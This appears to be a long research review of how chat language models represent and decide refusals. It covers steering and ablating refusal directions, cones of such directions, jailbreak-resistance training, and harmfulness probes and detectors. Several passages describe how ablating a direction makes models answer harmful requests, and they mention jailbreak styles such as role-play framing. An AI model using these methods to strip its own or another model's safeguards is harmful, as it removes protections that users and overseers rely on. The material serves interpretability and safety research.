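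Rewriting safety requests as ones beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 of 50 before steering to 26 after it. Three rewrites towards safety had smaller effects, raising safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33. The other two rewrites, which turned safety requests into unclear ones or into requests for unsupported media, produced no increase.

The researchers conclude that the directions primarily track the reason for refusing, but only one of the six rewrites strongly supports this. Gains of four to seven replies out of 50 are small, and the researchers compared the results with unsteered Gemma. A comparison with Gemma steered along the original directions would have isolated the effect of rewriting the requests. The researchers suggest that a plainly harmful request draws a safety refusal however it is phrased, which would explain the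 two failures. If so, the reason Gemma gives depends on both the request and the direction.

### Steering along any direction

Adding any of the eleven directions increases both correct refusals of harmful requests and mistaken refusals of benign ones. The researchers tested each direction on 200 requests, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that the model refused half of each group before steering. When they steered Gemma strongly, it refused at least 98% of the harmful requests and at least 88% of the benign ones, whichever direction they used. They describe this as a shared one-dimensional control. If the directions belonged to separate mechanisms, adding the hate-speech direction might instead have made a model refuse hate speech and little else.

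Strong steering is a poor test of this claim, however, because a model that refuses everything behaves the same whichever direction was used. Results at lower strengths are more informative. At an intermediate strength, Gemma refused 91% to 99% of harmful requests across all eleven directions, but it also mistakenly refused 38% to 82% of benign requests, depending on the direction. The four capability directions produced the fewest mistaken refusals, 38% to 40%.

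The capability directions seem to be weaker, needing more strength to have the same effect, rather than more selective. At the intermediate strength, the direction for crimes or torts made the model refuse 98% of harmful and 66% of benign requests. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person had nearly the same effect at the next strength up, with refusal rates of 100% and 66%.

The same pattern appears in Llama under gentler steering. Before steering, Llama refused 44% of harmful and 26% of benign requests. The direction for incomplete requests raised those rates to 46% and 30%. At the same strength, the direction for crimes or torts raised them to 60% and 31%, but at half that strength it also gave 46% and 30%. Both directions seem to produce much the same trade-off between refusing harmful and benign requests, but the direction for crimes or torts has a larger effect at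 a given strength.

The published figures leave some doubt about where Gemma's two refusal rates start. The researchers write that both begin at 50% and rise together as steering gets stronger. But at the weakest strength in their results, mistaken refusals were between 20% and 29%, while refusals of harmful requests were already between 89% and 97%. Either weak steering made Gemma much better at telling harmful from benign requests, or the 50% starting point came from a different measurement. Because refusals of harmful requests were near their maximum at every strength, Gemma's results also leave little room for one direction to do better than another.

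How the researchers counted refusals also matters, especially for the capability sets. They used an automatic classifier that agreed with human judges on 96.3% of the test replies where the judges agreed with one another. The judges disagreed on about 11% of replies, many of which asked for clarification or stated a limitation before offering some help. The classifier tended to count such replies as refusals. A direction that makes the model ask for more details can therefore raise the refusal rate without making the model decline anything.

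### Different reasons for the same refusal

The directions did change how the models refused. One model was asked how to steal money from an old lady. When steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI assistant and wasn't capable of stealing. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand. The direction for crimes or torts produced a reply that stealing wasn't right.

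To measure this, the researchers used a language model to sort replies to 25 harmful requests per direction by the reason each reply gave. The table shows Gemma's most common reason under each direction and its mistaken refusals at the intermediate strength.

| Direction | Most common reason | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, harmful requests | Safety (100%) | 59% |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | Safety (60%) | 65% |
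| CoCoNot, safety concerns | Safety (56%) | 56% |
| SorryBench, crimes or torts | Safety (88%) | 66% |
| SorryBench, hate speech | Safety (72%) | 65% |
| SorryBench, inappropriate topics | Safety (100%) | 60% |
| SorryBench, unqualified advice | Safety (100%) | 82% |
| CoCoNot, treating the model as a person | Inability (100%) | 38% |
| CoCoNot, incomplete | Unclear request (76%) | 38% |
| CoCoNot, no determinable answer | Inability (92%) | 40% |
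| CoCoNot, unsupported | Inability (100%) | 38% |

Which of these directions is used therefore affects how Gemma words its refusals but has little effect on whether it refuses. The effect on wording was weaker in the other models. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person still produced mostly safety refusals in Qwen, and safety was also the most common reason for refusal in Llama. In Qwen, steering along the direction for incomplete requests usually produced replies that were not refusals.

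In all three models, all seven safety directions produced mainly safety refusals. The researchers sorted replies into five types, with a single type for everything unsafe, illegal or unethical, so a reply citing theft and one citing harassment would have counted as the same type. The result shows that the models use the distinction between *shouldn't* and *can't* in their replies, but the experiment didn't test whether they use distinctions between kinds of harm.

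### Shared and specialised features

Different directions can have the same effect on refusal if they combine the same features in different amounts. For example, one direction might contain two perpendicular features in a ratio of 3 to 1, and another in a ratio of 1 to 3. The dot product of (3, 1) and (1, 3) is 6 and each has length √10, so their cosine similarity is 0.6. If both features lead to refusal, adding enough of either direction will make the model refuse.

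The researchers proposed an explanation of this kind after examining Gemma with public sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features. For each set of requests, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered benign ones. They compared the top 1,000 from each of the eleven sets. Many features appeared in every list and a smaller number in only one or a few, which the researchers describe as a shared core with a specialised tail. Adding a direction built from ten refusal features also made Gemma refuse more often, while random features had much weaker and less regular effects.

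The size of the core is uncertain. An earlier version of the analysis found between 421 and 591 features common to all eleven lists, depending on the layer. A later version gives 878 to 893, but in the researchers' pairwise comparisons, two of the lists share only 731 to 787 features. Any feature common to all eleven lists must also be common to those two, so the earlier figures are more plausible.

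A cut-off of 1,000 is also lenient. Features that are rarely active in either group may fill the end of each list, and the lists could share these features for reasons unrelated to refusal. The shared benign pool adds to this overlap, since a feature that happens to be inactive on those prompts has an advantage in most of the rankings.

The specialised features are more relevant to distinctions between harms. The researchers had GPT-4 describe the prompts that most activated each feature, and found features for ridicule and veiled threats in the hate-speech set and for how-to requests in the crime set. But the descriptions depended heavily on which prompts GPT-4 saw. It linked one feature to malware and doxxing when the prompts came from the crime set, to transcribing attached media when they came from the unsupported set, and to missing or external content when they came from all the benchmarks.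 The feature may respond to something that all these requests have in common, or GPT-4 may have described the prompts rather than the feature. Either way, the feature's label in the crime set is not good evidence that Gemma has a feature for malware.

### Removing the directions

Ablation gave different results from steering. In the first of two ablation experiments, the researchers removed one safety direction and tested the model on eleven sets of requests, according to the appendix to a later version of the paper. The appendix repeats the Gemma figures from an early results table, which appears to show the effects of removing eleven different directions.

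That experiment suggests that different kinds of refusal partly overlap. Before the ablation, Gemma refused every harmful or unanswerable request in the test. Afterwards, it refused between 0% and 15% of requests in the seven safety sets, but between 34% and 45% in the four capability sets. Refusals that cite inability or an unclear request seem to depend partly on something besides the safety direction. An informal forum post, *experiments on refusal shape in llms*, similarly reports that removing a direction computed from safety-related requests stopped refusals of those requests but not of policy-related ones.

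In the second experiment, the researchers removed each of the eleven directions in turn and tested each resulting model on the same pool of requests. Most removals had little effect. In Gemma, ten of the eleven reduced refusals by 3% or less, and the other reduced them by 14%. In Qwen, eight reduced refusals by less than 13%, but the other three, all of directions from the safety group, reduced them by between 48% and 92%.

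Although removing one kind of refusal leaves the rest in place, the kinds cannot have wholly separate causes, because removing a single direction can stop most refusals. The researchers built this direction from a more varied selection of harmful requests, and removing it eliminated 76% of refusals in Gemma, 87% in Qwen and 61% in Llama. However, they chose Llama's test requests because a Qwen model had refused them, so Llama may have answered some of them even without the removal.

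A simple model with one shared cause can account for both results and for the success of steering. This calculation is again not the researchers' own. Suppose that the activation for each kind of request is c + s, where c is a shared part that causes refusal and s is specific to that kind. Suppose also that c and every s have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and that benign requests have an activation of zero. The directions for any two kinds then have a cosine of 0.5.

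- Adding any of the directions adds the whole of c, so steering along any of them causes refusals.
- Removing the direction for one kind takes away only half of c from a request of another kind. If half of c is enough to trigger a refusal, the model still refuses.
- Removing the average of all eleven directions takes away the whole of c from every kind of request, because the specific parts mostly cancel in the average.

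Five directions that each combined requests from all eleven sets removed between 17% and 64% of Qwen's refusals, depending on which requests the researchers selected. Variety also can't fully explain why the varied selection succeeded. That selection came from WildGuardMix, but so did one of the single-set directions, which removed only 2% of Gemma's refusals. How researchers select prompts clearly matters a great deal, so it is risky to attribute a failed ablation to the model itself.

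The shared part seems to matter more for some kinds of request than for others. In Gemma, removing the varied direction eliminated 96% of refusals in the safety group but only 25% in the capability group. In Qwen, it eliminated 92% and 76%. This again suggests that harmfulness and inability lead to refusal through partly different mechanisms, more so in Gemma than in Qwen.

The ablations show much less about whether different kinds of harm have separate refusal mechanisms. Each of the eleven kinds of request made up about 9% of the common test pool on average, so ablating a direction should have had an overall effect of roughly that size if it removed every refusal of its own kind. For ten of Gemma's directions, the effect was much smaller. Ablating them apparently left most refusals in place even for the kind of request they came from, so the refusals that remained for other kinds are not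 evidence that hate speech and crime, for example, have separate mechanisms.

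## Other tests of whether refusals have separate causes inside the model

Subtracting average activations gives one direction for each set of prompts, even if the model has several ways of reaching a refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions without using averages. They studied seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

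Their search starts from a random vector and adjusts it by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. Adding the vector must make the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it must make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. The training prompts were 1,184 harmful instructions from a mixed safety benchmark and an equal number of harmless ones.

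The results suggest that the usual refusal direction represents more than refusal. Ablating it lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8. Ablating the new direction had a similar effect on refusals but lowered the TruthfulQA score only to 56.7.

### Cones of refusal directions

The researchers then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They took a few perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N and considered every combination

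r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

These combinations fill a quarter of a plane for two vectors and an eighth of three-dimensional space for three. If every direction in such a region controls refusal, the region is called a *concept cone*.

Wollschläger and colleagues report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they studied, after testing 256 random directions from each cone. The weakest directions in a cone had less effect as the number of dimensions grew, with a clear drop at five dimensions in Gemma 2 2B. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have longer activation vectors, with 5,120 entries in the largest Qwen model and 1,536 in the smallest.

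A cone can exist even when refusal has a single cause. In a network invented here for illustration, harmful requests have the activation (2, 2) and benign requests have (0, 0). The network adds the two coordinates and refuses if the total exceeds 3. Ablating either coordinate from a harmful request lowers the total from 4 to 2, and ablating any direction between the two positive axes lowers it further, so the network answers in every case. Adding a vector of length 4 along any of these directions to a benign request gives a total of at least 4, so the network refuses. The whole quadrant is therefore a refusal cone, although the decision depends on one sum.

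### Why perpendicular directions can interact

Perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other at the point where a researcher ablates one of them. If r and v are perpendicular and v has length 1, then

r · (x − (v·x)v) = r·x

so removing v from the activation x leaves the part along r unchanged. But later layers can turn a difference along v into a difference along r, as they did with Park and colleagues' category residuals.

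Suppose the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second whenever the first is positive, so it turns (2, 1) into (2, 3). If a researcher ablates the first coordinate beforehand, the layer receives (0, 1) and leaves it unchanged. The second coordinate ends up at 1 instead of 3, even though the researcher ablated only a direction perpendicular to it.

Wollschläger and colleagues found the same effect between refusal directions. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual one, then ablated each in turn on 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later activations.

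The researchers therefore proposed a stricter test, *representational independence*. Two directions are independent in this sense if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer in a chosen set. The researchers added a penalty for such changes to their search. They found several directions that were nearly independent and still affected refusal much more than random vectors did. Each new direction had to be independent of all the earlier ones, and the later ones had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several directions together stopped more refusals than ablating one.

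The directions seem to carry separate signals, but these could still contribute to a single decision, so the evidence doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that refusal has several independent mechanisms. In the network that adds its two coordinates, removing one coordinate leaves the other at 2. If the network also had thousands of unrelated coordinates, so that removing one barely changed the activation's length, the two directions would almost exactly satisfy the definition. Removing both would lower the total more than removing one, as in Gemma, even though the network would still have only one rule for refusing.

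### Routes to refusal or kinds of harm

A five-dimensional cone probably doesn't represent five kinds of harm, because the search required each direction to control refusals across the whole mixture of harmful prompts. A direction that affected only refusals of fraud would have failed on most of those prompts, so the search selected against the directions that would best show separate mechanisms for different harms.

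The researchers acknowledge that their training targets may also limit how distinct the mechanisms can be. They intervened on the usual refusal direction, recorded the model's replies, and then trained every new direction to reproduce those replies.

Different directions within a cone seem to work better on different prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers drew several directions from a cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. This worked better than repeatedly sampling random replies under a single direction, at least for small numbers of samples. But the researchers did not sort the prompts by harm, and the differences could come from length, phrasing or how firmly the model refuses. The cones are therefore better evidence that several directions can affect refusal than that those directions correspond to different categories of harm.

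### Changes during safety training

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked in the opposite order, first measuring how safety training changed a model's activations and then trying to work out what each change did.

They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already refused many harmful requests, and trained it further to resist *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request or surround it with a story or role to get past a model's refusals. They used 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts for training. One version used supervised fine-tuning and another used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The average harmfulness of the model's replies to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

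The researchers fitted a linear map, Wx + b, that predicts each activation after training from the activation x before it. The predicted change is (W − I)x + b, where I is the matrix that leaves x as it is. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits the part that depends on x into

(W − I)x = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

Each term has a direction v that the change responds to, a direction u in which it moves the activation, and a strength σ. The v directions are perpendicular to one another. The researchers use squared strengths to measure each term's share of the change, so if there were only two terms, with strengths 3 and 1, the first would account for 9/(9 + 1), or 90%.

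Supervised fine-tuning changed the early layers almost entirely along a single direction, while more directions mattered in the middle layers. In later layers, the dominant direction predicted refusal about as well as an ordinary probe did. Several smaller directions also predicted refusal, although they were nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction.

To interpret the directions, Pan and colleagues traced each one back to the words that contributed most to it. In a prompt they wrote for this test, the dominant direction came mainly from the harmful subject, "divisive ideologies". One smaller direction came mainly from "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical". Another came mainly from the name ChatGPT, which is common in role-play jailbreaks, and a third from an instruction to reply eagerly within an imagined scene.

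Removing the third of these smaller directions from the trained model took away much of its ability to refuse jailbreaks that combine an imagined scene with an eager reply, but the model still refused other types. Removing the dominant direction eliminated the refusals altogether. So at least one small direction had the selective effect expected of a separate cause, but that effect was specific to a style of prompt rather than a kind of harm.

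The smaller directions also influence the dominant one. When the researchers removed most of the smaller directions and left the dominant one alone, the activations shifted along the dominant direction and the model refused less often. This is consistent with a network that combines several clues into a common decision. The researchers suggest that some of these clues are spurious, such as the word "Imagine", which indicates a jailbreak only because many jailbreaks contain it.

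Pan and colleagues' design made styles of prompt much easier to find than kinds of harm. They applied each jailbreak method to the same harmful requests, so the prompts varied systematically in style but not in subject. They also point out that their method misses features the model already had, such as the ability to recognise toxic content, because those features did not need to change during training. If the model already distinguished fraud from weapons, that distinction would not appear among the directions they found.

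It is also somewhat unclear what the supervised version learned. The main text describes its targets as refusals, but the appendix describes labels that mark prompts as safe or unsafe and classify the unsafe ones. If those labels specified the kind of harm, the training signal was not coarse.

### Questions about the model itself

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) examines how a model words its refusals, whereas the two studies above counted refusals without looking at their wording. It compares harmful requests with SELFREF, a set of prompts that ask a model to reveal things about itself, such as its system prompt (hidden instructions that come before a conversation), its safety rules or its training data. In the main test, Gemma-2-9B-IT declined or deflected every SELFREF prompt, often by talking about being a language model rather than about harm.

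The researchers fitted a linear boundary between the harmful requests and ordinary factual questions, and another between the SELFREF prompts and the same questions. The directions perpendicular to these boundaries had a cosine similarity of 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees.

That angle is weak evidence by itself, because each boundary came from ten prompts on each side in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where many boundaries separate the prompts perfectly. For the harmful prompts, the difference between averages lay about 47 degrees from the boundary direction for the same prompts. A classifier trained directly on harmful and SELFREF prompts was right on every held-out prompt, so the separation does not depend on the shared factual questions. But the two sets of prompts also differ in topic, which could explain the separation.

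Ablation gave stronger evidence that the refusals have separate causes. Khindkar and Povarova used a sparse autoencoder to identify the features most associated with harmful requests and those most associated with SELFREF, then removed each group in turn. Removing the harmful-request features lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% but left SELFREF refusals at 100%. Removing the SELFREF features lowered SELFREF refusals to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests.

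The SELFREF ablation mostly changed the form of the model's refusals. The refusal count relied on typical refusal phrases, so the researchers also had a language model separate outright refusals from deflections. After the ablation, outright refusals fell from 65% to 40% of replies, deflections rose from 35% to 50%, and the remaining 10% were neither. The SELFREF ablation had no clear effect on a separate scale of how far the model complied, but the ablation for harmful requests did have one.

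In the most direct test of wording, the researchers added the direction for harmful requests to the activations for SELFREF prompts. Here they used the difference between averages instead of the boundary direction. As they increased the strength, phrases about harm and formal refusal rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions produced no more than 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the prompts. When asked for its safety guidelines, it had originally introduced itself as an AI assistant, but with the direction added, it said it would not help with illegal or harmful activities.

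This is good evidence that a direction can change the stated reason for a refusal without any change to the request. The effect also appeared in the smaller Gemma-2-2B-IT, where the rate rose from 1.72 to 6.37. But the main test had only ten prompts. The phrase list also included "I cannot provide", so part of the increase may come from deflections becoming formal refusals rather than from more mentions of harm.

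Adding the SELFREF direction to harmful requests raised the rate of phrases about being a language model from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens, compared with 0.22 for a random direction. This increase of 2.54 is about a third of the 7.82 increase in the first effect, although the researchers describe it as about ten times smaller. Relative to its starting rate, the SELFREF effect is the larger of the two, about 13-fold against 4-fold. The two phrase lists also differ, so it is uncertain, at least in the larger model, whether the harmful direction carries much more information about wording. In the smaller model, the SELFREF direction had little effect.

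Khindkar and Povarova considered whether harmful and SELFREF requests have separate refusal circuits, or separate detectors that feed a shared one. They favour separate circuits because the two ablations had different effects at different depths. But late in the network, removing the features for harmful requests also made the model comply more with SELFREF prompts. The features most associated with harmful requests at that depth included ones for apologies and safety warnings. This late-network result fits a shared final stage at least as well as separate circuits, and three layers are too few to settle the question.

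### Refusals for lack of knowledge

A model may also decline because it doesn't know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared this with refusing on safety grounds, and took more care than most earlier studies to match the prompts. They built 213 groups of four similar questions. In their example, all four ask how to find a phone number:

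- for a fictional character, which the model cannot know
- for a named resident of the user's apartment building, which would invade someone's privacy
- for the Library of Congress, which the model can answer
- for the building's management office, which it can also answer

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, and a version of each that they trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept only groups in which all six models refused the first two questions and answered the others. This gives clean comparisons but excludes borderline cases.

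They computed one direction from the unknowable questions and their answerable partners, and another from the unsafe questions and their safe partners. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the comparison of eleven kinds of request, had found separate clusters for safety and capability refusals, but the two kinds look much more alike when topic and wording are matched.

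Separate partners avoid the shared-baseline problem in the eleven-way comparison, but some of the similarity may reflect the difference between people and institutions rather than refusal. In the example, both changes replace an individual with an institution, and the instructions for generating the answerable questions favoured public institutions for both kinds.

Son and colleagues then split each direction into a shared part and a part specific to its type. Let k and s be the knowledge and safety directions scaled to length 1, c their cosine similarity, and m the direction halfway between them. Then

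k = √((1 + c)/2) m + (k − s)/2

s = √((1 + c)/2) m − (k − s)/2

With a cosine of c = 0.70, the shared part has length 0.92 and the specific part 0.39. The published lengths match this calculation, so they add no evidence beyond the cosine. The specific parts are also exact opposites, so adding the "knowledge-specific" direction is the same as subtracting the "safety-specific" one.

In a separate test, a probe trained to tell unsafe questions from their safe partners was right on 80% to 86% of the knowledge questions. A probe trained on the knowledge questions was right on only 58% to 63% of the safety questions, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers infer that safety refusals depend more on the shared part. But the difference could also arise if the second probe recognised unknowable questions by their fictional names, which would help little with unsafe questions about real people.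 The same asymmetry appeared in two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

### Steering the stated reason

Son and colleagues used steering to test whether these directions affect behaviour. Adding either the knowledge or the safety direction generally made the further-trained models refuse more of the questions they would otherwise answer. The effect was large in Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. A common cause of refusal would produce this result, since both directions contain the shared part.

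The study measures an effect on how often models refuse, but offers much less evidence about the reasons they give. The researchers show replies to one matched pair of questions. Adding the knowledge-specific part made these replies focus more on missing knowledge, and adding the safety-specific part made them focus more on safety. The researchers did not count reasons over a larger set of replies.

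The words associated with the directions support the same conclusion. In the further-trained Llama model, the shared direction favours words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two types separates words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". These are the words that the final activations favour, not a count of the words the model wrote.

Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and later settles on the grounds. Their main evidence is that the knowledge and safety activations separate sharply along the type-specific axis only near the end of the network. But they took that axis from the final layer, so the algebra guarantees that the two types fall on opposite sides there. The pattern also held when they took the axis from other layers, which strengthens their evidence. But they did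 not adjust for the length of the activations, which usually grows with depth, so an early difference would look smaller than a late one. Their probes could also tell the two types apart better than chance at every layer, so the model may work out the grounds in early layers, well before it puts them into words.

### The decision and its explanation

Together, the four studies support the idea that several signals feed into a shared influence on whether a model refuses, but they are less clear about where those signals combine. Perpendicular directions, additive effects and different wording are all compatible with one final decision. The selective ablations in Llama and Gemma show that some of the signals before that decision matter more for certain prompts.

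The explanation a model gives can change separately from its decision about whether to refuse. Khindkar and Povarova's model first answered a request with an introduction. After they added a direction, it responded to the same request by declining to reveal its guidelines, saying that doing so might cause harm. Because the request was the same, the new explanation came from the added direction. A refusal that mentions illegality is therefore poor evidence that the model refused because it had recognised a crime.

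None of these tests separates one kind of harm from another. Khindkar and Povarova averaged ten harmful prompts, on topics from chemical weapons to counterfeit money, into one direction. Son and colleagues also pooled their safety questions, which included 15 about impersonation and fraud and 6 about physical harm or weapons. A model could distinguish refusals made for safety from those made for lack of knowledge, or harmful requests from questions about itself, and still treat every harmful request identically. To test whether refusals of different harms have separate causes, researchers would have to intervene on a signal for fraud, for example, and check whether refusals of weapons requests stayed the same, using prompts matched closely enough to rule out wording as the explanation.

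## Probing for kinds of harm in the request

The refusal directions in the eleven-way comparison came from activations measured just before the model replies. By then, the model may have reduced its representation of the request to a signal to refuse, which could be similar for fraud and weapons. The kind of harm might be easier to detect slightly earlier, at the end of the request.

### Two points in the prompt

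A chat program wraps each instruction in a template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, measured activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the template. Activations at both positions can depend on the whole instruction. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

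Harmfulness and refusal usually coincide, so the researchers collected the exceptions, which were harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Llama 3, for instance, declined to explain how to "strangle options", a question about financial trading. The researchers then took three steps at each of the two positions:

1. They averaged the activations of refused harmful requests to get one centre, μ_R, and those of answered harmless requests to get another, μ_A.
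2. For each exception, with activation h, they computed the score cos(h, μ_R) − cos(h, μ_A).
3. A positive score placed the exception with the refused harmful requests, and a negative score placed it with the answered harmless ones.

At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model had answered mostly clustered with other harmful requests, and harmless requests it had refused mostly clustered with other harmless ones. At the end of the template, these requests instead clustered by whether the model had refused them. Of the end of the instruction and the nearby tokens tested, only the end of the instruction showed the harmfulness pattern in all three models.

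The origin of the prompts could explain part of this result. The answered harmful requests came from three collections, two of which also supplied the refused harmful requests. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, and the XSTest requests that the model answered were included in the harmless centre. A network that grouped requests by the style of their collection would therefore produce the same pattern at the end of the instruction, but not the reversal at the end of the template.

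Punctuation is a particular risk, because the last token of an instruction may be a full stop. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that final punctuation alone is almost enough to separate two popular instruction sets, AdvBench (harmful) and Alpaca (ordinary). Zhao and colleagues used both sets and do not mention correcting for this. However, Llorente-Saguer could still separate harmful from harmless requests in 12 small models after stripping the punctuation, with an average ranking score of 0.982, where 0.5 is guessing.

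Some of those 12 models had been modified so that they no longer refuse. Their scores were within 0.003 of the ordinary chat models' scores, which supports the claim that information about harm does not depend on the ability to refuse.

### The reply-inversion test

Grouping shows that harmfulness can be decoded from a model's activations, but not whether the model uses that information. To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either one to the activations on harmless requests could make the model refuse. In Llama 3, the highest refusal rates were 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction.

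Refusals can't show what each direction does, because a model might refuse after judging a request harmful or might simply start to decline. The researchers needed a task in which these two effects lead to different answers, and they built one as follows:

1. They put an instruction into a sentence that reports what a user wants to do.
2. They asked whether the user's prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not.
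3. They added or subtracted one of the directions and recorded whether the answer changed.

For a harmless instruction, the model should answer "No". Adding a direction that makes the instruction seem harmful should change the answer to "Certainly", a word that normally begins a helpful reply. If the direction only pushes the model towards declining, the answer should remain "No". The table shows the main pattern in Qwen2.

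| Instruction | Change to the activations | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Certainly |

The comparison was slightly uneven because the researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to the text before the question, but applied the refusal direction to the entire input, including the question and the template. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect on the answer when confined to the instruction. Confining both directions to the same text is arguably a fairer test, and there the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement of harm far more than the refusal direction did.

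The word "No" is also ambiguous, since it can be a refusal or a negative answer. Subtracting the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly" even for harmless instructions, so this direction may partly control whether the model agrees or disagrees. This fits the researchers' view that the refusal direction carries surface signals about the reply rather than a judgement of the request. They found similar results with other wordings of the question and in Llama 3. They used a different question for Llama 3 because smaller models sometimes answered the original instruction instead of the question.

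### Harmfulness directions for different categories

The same study tested whether harmfulness directions differ between kinds of harm. It computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each of the eleven categories in CatQA, a set of harmful questions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories. The corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89, close to the high similarities between kinds of harm in the eleven-way comparison. The harmfulness directions differed in all three models, but more in Qwen2 and Llama 3 than in the older Llama 2.

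A cosine of 0.6 does not establish that the model represents different kinds of harmfulness, because the topic of a request could produce it. Consider an invented network with two coordinates, one for harmfulness and one for topic. Fraud requests have the activation (2, 1), weapons requests have (2, −1), and general harmless requests have (0, 0). The network represents the harmfulness of fraud and weapons identically. But subtracting the harmless activation gives the directions (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine similarity is

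(2 × 2 − 1 × 1) / (√5 × √5) = 3/5 = 0.6

If the shared coordinate doubles while the topic coordinate stays the same, the directions become (4, 1) and (4, −1) and their cosine rises to 15/17, or 0.88. So the difference between 0.6 and 0.89 could arise simply because topic matters less, relative to the shared signal, by the end of the template. This would not be surprising, because the last token of an instruction depends on what the user wrote, while the template always ends with the same token.

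Steering gives better evidence that the categories differ in harmfulness as well as topic. Zhao and colleagues took harmful requests from the hate category, subtracted the harmfulness direction of one category at a time, and asked the model the reply-inversion question. When they subtracted the direction for hate or adult content, the model answered "No" to every request, so it no longer classified any of them as harmful. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning produced "No" for only 32% of the requests, and subtracting the average direction across all categories produced it for 52%.

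Part of this difference may arise because some directions contain more harmfulness than others. CatQA's political category includes lobbying and election advertising, which are milder than racial hatred, so subtracting its direction may remove less of whatever all harmful requests share. Averaging also produces a shorter vector. The average of eleven equally long directions with pairwise cosines of 0.6 is only about 80% as long as each of them. The published comparison covers just one model and one category of test requests, so it is only suggestive evidence that the model uses category-specific information.

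### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the grouping score into a detector called *Latent Guard*. It averages the score at the end of the instruction over all layers and flags a request when the average is positive. They computed the centres from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They compared the detector with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model built to detect unsafe content.

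Latent Guard, using Qwen2's activations, recognised 75.0% of harmful requests that Qwen2 had accepted after persuasive rewording, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It correctly classified 91.6% of harmless requests that Qwen2 had wrongly refused, compared with 50.0% for Llama Guard 3. On requests inserted into role-play templates, however, its accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 91.4% for Llama Guard 3. Further training the models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness scores of such requests.

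The detector did much worse on unfamiliar text. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught between 20% and 51% of unsafe texts, depending on the category. After the researchers added a small number of harmful examples from the same dataset, such as 50 from its sexual category, the range rose to 83–95%. They attribute the original failure to limited coverage of different harms.

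But these texts also look different from the training examples, since most of them aren't clear instructions. Examples of one harm could improve detection of all the others by teaching the detector what text from this dataset looks like. The detector would then flag the dataset's safe texts too, but the published results cover only the unsafe ones. The Llama 2 version raises a similar concern. It did well on OpenAI's unsafe texts without extra examples, but it correctly classified only 35.3% of the safe prompts in another dataset, ToxicChat.

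### Fifty-five probes and ten safe prompts

CatQA divides each of its eleven categories into five subcategories, such as identity theft and phishing under fraud, or drugs and weapons under illegal activity. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate linear probe for each of the 55 subcategories in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each probe had ten harmful prompts from its subcategory and ten safe prompts from Alpaca. It computed

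f(x) = σ(w·x + b)

for the activation x of every token, where w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ is the same function as in the reward-model loss.

The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data, with little variation between subcategories. The researchers then tested them on 100 harmful prompts from another benchmark and 100 school mathematics problems, and counted a prompt as harmful if any of the 55 probes classified it as harmful. Average accuracy fell to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes usually classified the mathematics problems as safe. Most errors were harmful prompts that all 55 probes missed, especially in the earliest and latest layers.

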